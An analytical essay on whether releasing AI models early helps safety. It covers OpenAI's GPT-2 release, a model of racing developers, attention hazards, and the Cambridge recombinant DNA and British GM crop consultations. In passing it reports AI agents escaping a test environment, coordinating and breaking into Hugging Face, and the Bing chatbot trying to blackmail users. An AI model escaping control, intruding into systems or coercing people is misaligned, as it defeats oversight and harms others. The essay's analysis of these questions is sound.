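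GPT-2 is a weaker example of learning from public use than it first appears. OpenAI could compare the full model with the smaller ones before release because its partners already had private access to it. From the public release of the smaller versions, OpenAI mainly learned that no obvious wave of misuse followed. That was reassuring about GPT-2, but OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as models wrote more reliably.

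OpenAI's account of the GPT-2 release later changed. In its 2024 comment to the US government, it described the staged release as successful and said the lack of significant misuse had given it the confidence to publish the full model. A year later, it called its initial decision to withhold the model an example of "outsized caution" that followed from the discontinuous view.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who helped write the May 2019 update, objected publicly. As Nolan reported, he said that the GPT-2 release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because the company had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each step. He denied that any of the caution depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. He was more worried about the lesson OpenAI seemed to be drawing. He feared that if the company dismissed past concerns as alarmist,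 it would keep releasing models until somebody produced overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

Brundage is right about the method. VentureBeat's *OpenAI releases curtailed version of GPT-2 language model* quotes a 2019 report in which OpenAI researchers said they had staggered the releases so that findings from smaller models could guide decisions about larger ones. That is very close to what OpenAI now calls iterative deployment. OpenAI's motive is less clear. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that if researchers ever built AGI, they would need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. So GPT-2 was partly a rehearsal, as OpenAI later said. But people can rehearse for AGI without expecting it to arrive suddenly, so Clark's remark does not contradict Brundage.

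Mowshowitz also defended the caution over GPT-2, arguing that a developer releases a model gradually to test whether it is harmless while the developer can still turn it off. This describes GPT-3 better than GPT-2. In 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through its own servers, partly so that it could restrict access if harmful uses appeared. With GPT-2, OpenAI could hold back the next version but could not recall versions that people had already downloaded.

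### Ilya Sutskever's change of view

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and co-wrote its GPT-2 announcement, left in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence. His new company planned a "straight shot", which meant building a safe superintelligence without first selling weaker products.

In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the plan still had merit, because a company with nothing to sell avoids the difficult trade-offs that competition forces on its rivals. But over the previous year he had come to place more importance on deploying AI "incrementally and in advance". He said people find it very hard to imagine systems that don't exist yet, much as they find it hard to imagine being old and frail. An essay about powerful AI may be interesting to read, but he called watching an AI do what the essay describes "incomparable". He thought most people who work on AI also have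 trouble imagining such systems.

Sutskever predicted that once AI became visibly powerful, fierce competitors would begin to work together on safety, governments and the public would want to act, and developers would become "much more paranoid". He said only that his change of mind might affect his own company's plans. He also pointed out that even the straight shot would have ended in a gradual release, so the question was what to release first.

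Patel suggested another reason, closer to OpenAI's, which is that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them. Sutskever was less concerned with finding faults than with getting people to take powerful AI seriously. If he is right, the public discussion that other supporters of early engagement recommend will achieve little until people can see powerful AI for themselves. Even so, a developer could show people a powerful system at work without letting everyone use it. Seeing it will not make everyone more careful either, because the same demonstration may frighten legislators and excite investors.

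### Three arguments for moving fast now

Alexander thought that OpenAI's published reasons could not explain how fast it was moving. On Astral Codex Ten, he reconstructed three further arguments from debates he had heard, but made clear that he was guessing at the company's thinking. He believes that rapid progress uses up time that researchers need to prepare. According to each argument, losing some of that time now would gain more useful time later.

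One argument is that the most careful developer should keep going at full speed for now and slow down just before dangerous systems arrive. Suppose it is two years ahead of its rivals. It can slow down for two years without losing control of the pace, but only once. Waiting would give researchers two more years to study systems that might invent weapons, which would be far more valuable than two more years to study chatbots that say offensive things.

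Alexander replied that leads don't last, and that this work moved everyone forward together without giving anyone a commanding lead. DeepMind thought it was establishing a lead, but OpenAI caught up. OpenAI then thought it was establishing one, but within months of its releases Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models, and small start-ups had comparable image generators.

The argument from computing power is that doing research early makes AI less likely to jump suddenly from slightly smarter than people to much smarter. Researchers would like that transition to be slow, so that they can study the slightly smarter systems and perhaps get their help with safety research. If developers have already found most of the ways to get better results from a given amount of computing power, further progress will depend on building bigger computers. That takes time, and other people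 are likely to notice. If developers hold back now, many of those improvements will remain undiscovered, and a fairly smart AI could find them itself and become much smarter before anyone noticed.

Alexander did not separately answer the point about a sudden jump, but he questioned how much researchers would gain from extra time with more advanced systems. That question also matters to the argument about leads. The safety researchers he had spoken to already had enough work to do on existing models and would have preferred to understand them before the next generation came out. One said the arguments for speed had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on.

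The last argument is that an early scare could be useful. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot tried to blackmail its users, nobody was hurt and people laughed it off. Sooner or later a stronger system will do something frightening, and governments and companies may then respond together. It would be better if this happened five years before the most dangerous systems arrive than five months before, and moving faster now might lengthen that interval. Alexander answered that a government might ignore the crisis or make it worse. He had a similar doubt about all three arguments, because they assume that companies rushing now will act responsibly when the stakes are higher.

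The arguments about leads and computing power favour fast research, which a developer could do without releasing anything. They support public release mainly because it can fund research, as when OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 partly to pay for more. The alarm argument seems to depend more directly on public release, but an unreleased system can also cause an alarm, as OpenAI found in 2026.

### Whether lessons from weak systems carry over

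In August 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was still arguing for iterative deployment over research behind closed doors. According to 虎嗅网's *奥特曼最新采访* (2026), a Chinese summary of a podcast interview, he had expected GPT-4 to overturn the software industry in 2023, but people kept using the same tools and working in the same ways. He thought this inertia was good because it makes the transition smoother. But if institutions change as slowly as customers do, they also need more time between releases.

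In early September, shortly before OpenAI began releasing its Astra model, Altman wrote on X that the world needs to understand "how models perform in the real world". The Tribune, which reported the post, also quoted him as saying that OpenAI was slowing down the models after Astra so that it could do enough safety work.

By then OpenAI had already learned from an incident involving a model it had not released. In July, AI agents running on the model had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*, Altman called the incident the company's "biggest single redirection" in safeguards and policy. The incident was also roughly the kind of alarm that Alexander had described. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* reports that OpenAI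 moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work.

In November Altman described the Hugging Face incident and similar ones as part of the learning process, and said that facing reality was the only way OpenAI knew to make the technology safe, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese report of his remarks. But the incident is poor evidence for public release, because OpenAI learned from it without releasing the model. It also casts doubt on how well lessons from weaker models carry over to stronger ones. Altman recalled thinking "Okay, we're in a different league now" when the agents discovered one another and coordinated, which surprised him even after years of releasing weaker models.

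OpenAI has since proposed something firmer than its 2023 exit clause. In an essay of 30 November 2026, summarized in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), the company argued that developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each new capability threshold. The test for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. All developers would follow the same standards, so that the more careful ones would not fall behind. Under this proposal, a good record with the last model would not be enough to justify moving to a more capable one.

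The case for early release depends on lessons from weak systems being useful for strong ones. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Some lessons probably last. A company that has learned to recognise state-backed hackers among its customers will still need that skill when its models improve. Other lessons lose their value. In 2019, OpenAI found that text from larger versions of GPT-2 was harder to detect, and it expected the problem to get worse. Lessons about how a model behaves without close direction may be the least reliable, because a stronger model can do things that a weaker one could not attempt. To show that early release is working, OpenAI would have to identify safeguards it developed by watching people use one model, and demonstrate before the next release that they still work on the new one.

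## The case that early release and publicity speed up the danger

The main objection to early release is that releasing one AI model may bring the next sooner, leaving less time to apply the lessons learned, even if they carry over. Some critics add that merely talking about powerful AI can hasten it by attracting people who want to build it. The two claims need different evidence, and a person can accept the first without accepting the second.

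### How harmless products use up time

On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compared OpenAI's 2023 statement to an oil company's promise to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. He expected OpenAI's supporters to call this unfair because every half-degree of warming does some harm, whereas chatbots do hardly any and AI becomes dangerous only later. He wrote that people worried about AI would reply that "the fun chatbots burn timeline", meaning that they use up the time left before AI becomes dangerous.

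Anything that speeds up the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, leaves researchers less time to learn how to control it, even if the product involved never hurts anyone. Alexander cited the forecasting website Metaculus, whose users had expected superintelligence around 2043, twenty years away. After OpenAI's advances, they expected it in 2031, eight years away. He suspected that they had overreacted, but even a shift of three years would have left researchers with seventeen years instead of twenty.

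His complaint covers research as well as release, but release gives investors a reason to fund competitors and shows rivals what works. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, observed that just showing that something, such as a nuclear bomb, is possible can make others more likely to succeed in copying it.

Bostrom also explained why a leader may gain nothing by hurrying. Suppose a country cannot keep its weapons technology secret once it is more than about one generation ahead of its enemies. If it introduces new generations faster, its enemies advance faster too, so its lead stays the same while the weapons on both sides become more destructive. The country might do better to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead. Alexander made much the same argument when he said that OpenAI had moved everyone forward together, except that an AI company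 also needs income.

This is why Alexander wanted developers to wait after each release until society had adapted. He thought OpenAI was gradualist only in the sense that it didn't do all its research in secret and then release the results at once. He wrote that by early 2023, nobody thought society had even partially adapted to ChatGPT.

But some of the lost years may have been less useful than others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Claude's developer, Anthropic, called for slower progress but said slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense. He thought the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI, and compared studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. By September 2026 he believed an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

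Amodei was thinking mainly of researchers who try to make AI systems behave as intended. Schools and legislatures could have used the extra years even if those researchers could not. His company was also developing and selling models in 2023, so he had an interest in believing a slowdown then would have been pointless.

Release might discourage competitors. On 1 October 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, Sam Altman emailed OpenAI's board about releasing a model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wrote that such a release "helps discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models" and makes it harder for new projects to get funding. The email became public in 2026 through the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman* and is quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. This was a prediction, and how rivals behaved after ChatGPT is a better test of it. Altman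 also wanted to act soon, "before Stability or someone else does", so he was already responding to a competitor.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used a simple mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* to work out when competition makes developers take less care. In the model, several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, which is a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

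A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* = 0, but it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

The value of *µ* determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. A weaker team can easily overtake a stronger one by cutting safety when *µ* is small, but cutting safety rarely changes who wins when *µ* is large, because the teams usually differ too much in capability.

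Armstrong and colleagues then looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. In the simplest case, none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, including its own:

1. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*.
2. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e*, so the team's expected gain is *εse*/*µ*.
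3. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. This costs it *ε*/*n*.
4. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If that comes to 1 or more, the teams choose complete safety.

When *µ* and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. Extra rivals make each team less likely to win, so it has less reason to worry about the safety of its own AI, but it gains as much as before from reducing safety.

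Information about capabilities adds to the danger. When *µ* = 2 and enmity is at its maximum, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

When every team's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but the size of its lead limits how much safety it chooses. If its lead is 0.3 and enmity is 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster. If it chose a higher level, the second team would have a reason to cut its own safety and overtake it.

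In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to the case where nobody knows anyone's capability, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. Public releases have since made it much easier for developers to see how far ahead or behind they are. This is probably the model's most useful lesson about release, although published test results also give rivals some of this information.

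More rivals and more information don't always increase the danger. If teams know only their own capabilities, the weak ones take the most risks, and adding teams makes a weak winner less likely. With enmity (*e*) at 0.5 and *µ* at 5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3 percent to just over 1 percent. When *µ* and enmity are both low, publishing every team's capability can also be safer than having each team know only its own.

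Lower enmity always reduces the risk in the model, and Armstrong and colleagues suggested joint projects and mergers to achieve it. OpenAI's charter makes a promise of this kind, to stop competing with and start helping a careful project with compatible values if it comes close to AGI first. Alexander welcomed the promise but asked who would decide that a project qualified. By contrast, New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* says some AI leaders seem to believe that their own superintelligence will save humanity and a rival's will destroy it.

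The alarming results depend mostly on two assumptions, that finishing first matters enormously and that caution slows teams down. If second place were worth almost as much as first, teams would have little reason to neglect safety. If customers refused to buy unreliable AI, a careful developer might even gain an advantage. Armstrong and colleagues also fixed the number of teams in advance and had them race only once, so the model can't show whether a release attracts new rivals, and it leaves out what people might learn from earlier products, the main benefit that supporters of iterative deployment claim. The model explains how developers who want to avoid a disaster can still end up taking large risks, but its percentages are illustrations, not estimates of the real danger.

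### When talk attracts builders

Bostrom used the term "attention hazard" for the risk of drawing attention to a particularly powerful idea, even one that is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many options and may not know which would work best. If a government talks mainly about defending against engineered viruses, they may conclude that viruses are more promising than explosives. The better defenders are at finding their own worst weaknesses, the more their conclusions could help an attacker.

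Bostrom did not try to establish how common or serious such harms are. He warned that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because secrecy suggests that an idea is valuable. For example, *Spycatcher*, a memoir he considered rather dull, became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. He hoped that studying risks usually reduces them, but wrote only that "one likes to believe" this.

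His attacker means to do harm, whereas the founders of AI companies have mostly said that they want to prevent it, so a warning would have to affect them differently. Someone who hears that AI could transform or destroy the world might decide that it is worth building, or that they should build it before someone less careful does.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the standard example of how publicity can speed up the danger. He argues that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die. In February 2023 Sam Altman said that Yudkowsky had done much to accelerate AGI, and the early history of DeepMind and OpenAI gives this claim some support.

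*Book Review*, a post on the blog Millicosm about Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, describes how DeepMind got its first funding. Two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, went to America to look for investors. Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, which the reviewer calls "a convention for believers", and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who then introduced them both to the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel backed the company.

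Yudkowsky helped DeepMind by making an introduction, not by issuing a public warning. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, writes that he wanted to hasten "the singularity", the point at which AI would transform the world beyond recognition, before he became a pessimist. According to a *Book review* of Mallaby's history on the forum LessWrong, Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because DeepMind was going against received opinion. By late 2012 he had stopped, because the company had become too expensive and too mainstream. He sounds more like an investor looking for an unpopular bet than one persuaded by a warning.

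Warnings probably mattered more to OpenAI. In 2015, the year it was founded, Altman called superintelligence "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", according to New Humanist. An article announcing the company had a headline saying that Elon Musk had started it to make sure AI didn't destroy the world. The following year Musk accused DeepMind of wanting "one mind to rule the world". According to Alexander, people who worried about AI in the early 2010s wanted above all to avoid a race and hoped to let DeepMind proceed slowly. He says OpenAI ended that hope. If he is right, fear of AI helped create a second competitor.

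Hagey gives other reasons as well. While Altman ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, Thiel's complaints about technological stagnation steered him towards ambitious technologies, including AI. The two men also talked about the progress of a rival, DeepMind, and its success may have impressed Altman at least as much as anyone's warning.

Altman's remark is good evidence of what interested him and the people around him, since he was there, but he could not know what would have happened without Yudkowsky. Hassabis might have found another investor that year, and rapid progress in AI might have drawn the same people into the field a little later. Altman also had a motive for the remark, because it made one of his best-known critics partly responsible for the race. Founders' memories are also a biased sample, because they leave out everyone who heard the same warnings and went into safety research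 or stayed away from AI. Letters and investment records from the time would be better evidence, especially if they covered those people as well as the founders.

Some people suspect AI companies of welcoming the warnings. Alexander cites the writer Brian Chau, who thinks a company that calls its own products dangerous sounds modest while also telling everyone how powerful they are. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* rejects the idea that employees who speak out are doing marketing. It points out that their warnings have led politicians to call for pauses, just when the companies need rapid growth to justify their valuations.

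Publicity can therefore slow AI as well as speed it up, and the balance has probably shifted toward slowing it. When few people took AGI seriously, a warning could alert an investor to an opportunity he had overlooked. By 2026 investors already knew about the opportunity, and warnings were more likely to change voters' minds.

### Anxiety and empty consultation

Another worry is that warnings frighten people without making them better able to respond. Nathan Gardels made the first part of this claim in the title of *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety* (2026), published two days after Amodei called for slower progress. Bostrom had already noted that a vivid description can trigger states of mind that a dry one would not. But frightened people sometimes demand useful action, so the worry depends on whether their fear leads to such action.

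The events of September 2026 offer evidence for both sides. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to The American Conservative's *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*, nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies backed Amodei's proposal, and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders headlined the same event in Washington. But President Trump called AI risk a "HOAX". The magazine's *The Left Is Right About AI* argues that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents should have woken people up but instead "lessened our collective ability to deal with the dangers".

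Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) blamed some of the fear and confusion on the gap between most people, who find AI modestly useful, and many of those who build it, who are alarmed. Commentators' impressions like these don't measure how well anyone has prepared. Still, a warning as general as Coxon's gives most people few obvious ways to prepare.

Public participation can also make a decision look legitimate when the organisers have already made it. A developer might build a model, set a launch date and sign up customers, and only then ask a panel of citizens what they think. If the panel can suggest new safeguards but can't recommend delay, its report may help the developer claim public support it never had. Participants may also be less willing to take part again.

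To expose the worst cases, organisers could publish, before the consultation begins, a list of the decisions still open, and afterwards state what they changed and why they rejected other suggestions. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. Independence would make it harder for a company to arrange the answer it wanted, but it might also make the assembly easier for companies and governments to ignore. Amodei agrees that society must have a say and thinks slower progress would allow time for public deliberation. But the three steps he lists rely on outside evaluators, companies and governments, and none gives citizens a decision to make.

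### The replies

Developers often defend a release by saying that a rival would have gone ahead anyway. Google, Facebook and Anthropic quickly matched OpenAI's early models, which could mean that they were already close or, as critics argue, that OpenAI made them hurry. Only evidence about the rivals' plans before the release could distinguish between these explanations.

The reply that one company's restraint would achieve little gets weaker when every company uses it. Each may be right about its own restraint, but all of them together could have slowed down. This is the situation in the race model, and it is a better argument for an agreement between companies than for another release.

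The critics' argument has a gap, because launching a product early does not necessarily speed up research. If a company delays a chatbot for three months while its researchers keep working, advanced AI may arrive at almost the same time. Critics need to show that an early launch brought more money, people or urgency into the research.

A second reply is that if developers kept both their models and their worries private, a few executives would decide which risks everyone else had to face. Secrecy can also make a race harder to stop because, as Armstrong and colleagues note, it interferes with the trust rivals need to reach an agreement. These are good reasons for developers to disclose what they know, but weaker reasons to release their models.

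Finally, it is too late to keep the conversation among specialists. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* points out that Coxon's warning was hardly new, since Bostrom had published a book on superintelligence in 2014 and Stephen Hawking had regularly warned about AI. But the public had become more receptive. Fortune (2026) reports that organised opposition to data centres barely existed in May 2024, but trackers found that it had become the majority view in February and March 2026. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey around the time of Coxon's resignation, 64 percent said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 percent worried about higher electricity prices. Many people were therefore already uneasy about AI for more immediate reasons than extinction.

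This reply largely addresses the attention hazard from general warnings, because anyone able to build one of the most capable models has already heard that AI could be powerful and dangerous. But details can still be hazardous, since a report on which kinds of cyberattack a model does best could guide a criminal even if every fact in it were already public. A developer can warn the public that the danger exists and give the technical details only to the people who can fix the weaknesses.

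## What public participation changed, from recombinant DNA to AI

People who organise a public consultation usually believe that it mattered. To check, an outsider has to find out who took part, how much was still undecided at the time, what officials did next and what else could explain their actions. Few consultations have left enough evidence to do this. One that did began when a city council challenged its local university over a laboratory.

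### Recombinant DNA in Cambridge, Massachusetts

In 1974 many biologists agreed to postpone recombinant DNA experiments that might be hazardous. The next year, scientists, journalists and legal experts met at the Asilomar conference to discuss how to resume the work. The historian Robin Scheffler writes in *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025) that the meeting was about the conditions for doing the research, not whether to do it.

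The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, based its guidelines of June 1976 largely on the Asilomar discussions. It ranked experiments by the physical containment they needed, from P1 (least restrictive) to P4 (most restrictive). It could also require biological containment, the use of strains of bacteria or viruses that were unlikely to spread to people. Nobody proposed a role for the towns where the laboratories stood. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, had written to the Asilomar participants that such decisions needed public participation. Later scholars have often agreed, and *The Insights of Radical Science in the CRISPR Gene-Editing Era* (Botelho, 2019) notes their long-standing criticism of Asilomar as insular self-regulation.

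Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge for recombinant DNA research. In February 1976 it announced a public meeting in the classified ads of a local newspaper. The notice mentioned renovating space for research on "animal cells, tumors, viruses, and plasmids" but not recombinant DNA, and few people came. Some of Harvard's own biologists objected to the plan on safety grounds. In June the *Boston Phoenix* ran a cover story about the dispute, which a secretary passed to the mayor, Alfred Vellucci. He knew little about molecular biology but had long fought Harvard, and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard to solve the city's parking problem.

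Vellucci called a hearing for 23 June, and the crowd overflowed the room. The transcript, MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), shows him telling the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people there, including him, were laypeople who did not understand scientists' abbreviations. He also asked whether the experiments would be safer in a maximum-security laboratory far from any town. After a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that the council later added another three months.

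The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. Sullivan explained his choice of members in a City of Cambridge letter (1976). Some people had wanted a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but he thought the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. Others had wanted scientists, but he doubted he could find any who knew the subject and had not already taken a side in the scientific dispute over the hazards. He instead chose residents from different parts of the city, including a public health nurse, a structural engineer, a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases, a nun who worked for a hospital and a businessman who had once been mayor. Not every member was neutral, since the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky was sympathetic to Science for the People.

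Sullivan asked the board only whether P3 research in Cambridge might harm public health there. The board could hire scientific consultants and ask the universities' safety committees for reports. The members left aside what they called the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering. They wrote that because of the board's broad membership, they never had to worry about whether the universities would lose funds or researchers if the city banned the work. A panel of biologists would have found those possible losses harder to ignore.

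The board recommended letting P3 research go ahead with extra precautions, and the council agreed by nine votes to none on 7 February 1977. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines compulsory for everyone in the city and added requirements of its own:

- Each institution had to write a safety manual and train all its laboratory staff.
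- Its safety committee had to include a technician and at least one community representative with no ties to the institution.
- It had to test the organisms it made for resistance to common antibiotics, and try to find out whether any survived in its workers' bodies.
- A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee would review proposals and visit laboratories.
- The city could fine an offender $200 a day and close the laboratory.
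- Nobody could do experiments that needed more protection than P3 and the matching level of biological containment.

*Time*'s *Doomsday* played down the difference between the city's rules and the NIH guidelines, calling the rules only slightly stricter, and reported that most scientists were relieved. But the Nobel Prize-winning biologist David Baltimore complained to his university, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), that the city had forbidden research he wanted to do and the NIH allowed. Until Harvard finished its laboratory, some of its biologists had to borrow space at MIT, in New York or further away.

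The hearings changed the rules, though probably less than either side had feared or hoped. Harvard had planned to build its laboratory under the national guidelines alone. After the hearings it could still build, but the city could inspect the work and close it down. The citizens built on the safety system that experts had already written, adding local enforcement, wider committee membership and more attention to the health of laboratory workers.

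### Whether the hearings helped the biotechnology industry

Cambridge settled these rules about three years before a biotechnology company first chose a site there. The city later became the centre of the world's densest biotechnology cluster, and GBH's *Fifty years later Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026) says the hearings "paved the way" for it.

Scheffler found some direct evidence for this in the files of Biogen, the first company to arrive. In 1980 one of its investors warned that Cambridge's biohazards committee would limit what the company could do there and suggested neighbouring cities. Biogen's finance director found no suitable site in Somerville, and officials in Malden had their own worries. He concluded that Cambridge was preferable because the battle there "has been fought", while its neighbours remained uncertain.

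The Genetics Institute, another young company, planned a laboratory in Somerville, which had no recombinant DNA rules because no university there did such research. About 200 residents came to discuss the plan. One alderman asked the scientists how they thought people in Somerville felt, if the work had frightened the scientists themselves five years earlier. The city refused a permit and considered a complete ban, so the company tried Boston instead. Hundreds of residents turned out there too, and the company had to wait while the city council drew up rules. It opened a laboratory in Boston but had no room to expand into manufacturing, and in 1982 it moved to Cambridge.

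Predictable rules mattered because biotechnology companies had to borrow money to build laboratories. Venture capitalists would pay for research but not for laboratories, which could cost four times as much as ordinary offices and were hard to convert to other uses. The banks that lent the money wanted to know whether angry neighbours might stop the work before a company had repaid its loan. In Cambridge, lenders and landlords could ask the biohazards committee for proof that a company had gone through the city's approval process. By the early 1990s the industry's lobby was offering other towns a model ordinance much like Cambridge's. By 2024 about ninety communities in the area had rules on recombinant DNA.

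The companies had other reasons to come. Biogen's American advisers insisted on being close to MIT or Harvard, which in practice meant Cambridge. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025) also mentions the region's supply of talent and the professors who founded companies there. An industry could thrive without a Cambridge-style hearing. An equally important one grew around San Francisco, where companies tended to choose towns with lenient or indifferent officials. Genentech, for example, settled in industrial South San Francisco partly to avoid demands for regulation.

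The board's work did not end the public's fears. When Biogen arrived in 1980, a former member of the review board said that she and her neighbours were "very, very frightened". When the company met the board again, they discovered that some nearby homes depended on wooden sewer pipes more than a hundred years old, which leaked into basements. Biogen agreed to sterilise its waste before it reached the sewers. In 1981 the city revised its ordinance to cover large-scale commercial production, which mattered because the NIH guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money. A year later nobody came to oppose Biogen's plans to expand. By then people had several years' experience of the technology, and the city badly needed jobs and tax revenue. Vellucci privately told the head of the Genetics Institute that he would "roast" him in public but wanted the company to come.

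In 1978 the city accidentally repealed its recombinant DNA rules while passing another ordinance, and by the following year the biohazards committee had too few members to enforce anything. Biogen pointed out the mistake when it applied to move in. The company had money at stake and wanted settled rules, so it helped preserve an ordinance that public pressure had created.

The Cambridge hearings changed the law and gave at least two companies a reason to prefer the city. They also show that strict early rules don't necessarily drive an industry away. Nobody can tell whether the cluster would have been smaller without the hearings. The Genetics Institute's search comes closest to a fair comparison, because the company approached three neighbouring cities within about two years, but Somerville and Boston also differed from Cambridge in ways unrelated to the hearings.

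### The British debate on genetically modified crops

Britain's national debate on genetically modified (GM) crops in 2003 was much larger and came much later in the technology's development. Farmers had already been growing some of the crops in official trials to see how they affected wildlife. Campaigners had attacked the trial sites, and shops had withdrawn a GM tomato paste. The government had to decide whether farmers could grow the crops commercially. *On evaluating the GM Nation?* (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, 2006) reports that the government pledged to take laypeople's views into account along with those of its experts.

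The organisers began in November 2002 with nine workshops of 16 to 20 people, mostly members of the public who were not already involved in the issue. They wanted to hear how ordinary people approached GM crops before they wrote the materials for the main debate. That debate, called "GM Nation?", ran for six weeks from 3 June 2003. Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005), in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*, give its size:

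| Part of the debate | Estimated scale |
|---|---|
| National meetings | 6 meetings, about 1,000 people |
| Meetings run mostly by local authorities | About 40 |
| Meetings run mostly by local voluntary groups | More than 600 |
| Everyone who attended an open meeting | About 20,000 people |
| Visitors to the website | More than 24,000 |
| Completed questionnaires | 36,553 |
| Separate discussion groups | 10 groups, 77 people |

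Anyone could attend the open meetings, so the organisers expected people with strong views to fill them. They therefore recruited 77 people to separate groups, chosen to reflect the British population. Each group met twice, two weeks apart, and between meetings its members read about GM crops and kept diaries of what they found and whom they talked to. They filled in the same questionnaire at the start of each meeting so that the organisers could see how their views changed. The organisers concluded that people became more concerned about GM as they engaged with it. The results are enough to show that the open meetings missed something, although 77 people are too few to measure national opinion.

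In the open questionnaire, 54 percent of respondents never wanted GM crops grown in the United Kingdom, only 2 percent would accept them in any circumstances, and 8 percent were happy to eat GM food. These figures come from *Most Britons oppose GM crops*, a copy of the results from the anti-GM group GMWatch.

A team of outside researchers, including Rowe and Horlick-Jones, evaluated the debate. They attended events, interviewed organisers, gave participants questionnaires and commissioned a survey that put the debate's questions to a representative sample of 1,363 people (Ipsos, *GM Food*). They found that participants were more negative about GM food than the public, and that the debate had overestimated the strength of anti-GM feeling (FoodNavigator, *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report*, 2004). Some participants complained that nearly everyone at the national meetings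 opposed GM, so they could not have a proper argument with anybody on the other side.

People generally enjoyed the events and thought the organisers ran them fairly, but the evaluators judged that the debate had little influence on policy. They wrote that the government set its later policy "in accordance to other concerns and with no clear input from the debate results". Ministers relied heavily on the wildlife trials when they decided in March 2004 which GM crops to allow. They rejected GM beet and oilseed rape, which had been worse for wildlife than ordinary crops in the trials, and approved one type of GM maize in principle. Bayer, the company behind the maize, withdrew it within weeks.

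The organisers had listed an impact on government as a sign of success, and by that standard the debate largely failed. A House of Commons committee had already called it "an opportunity missed", according to TSO's *Conduct of the GM public debate* (2003). The committee blamed the government for a small budget and an "absurdly tight" deadline. The official reviews of the science and economics of GM crops and the results of the wildlife trials came out too late to inform the discussion.

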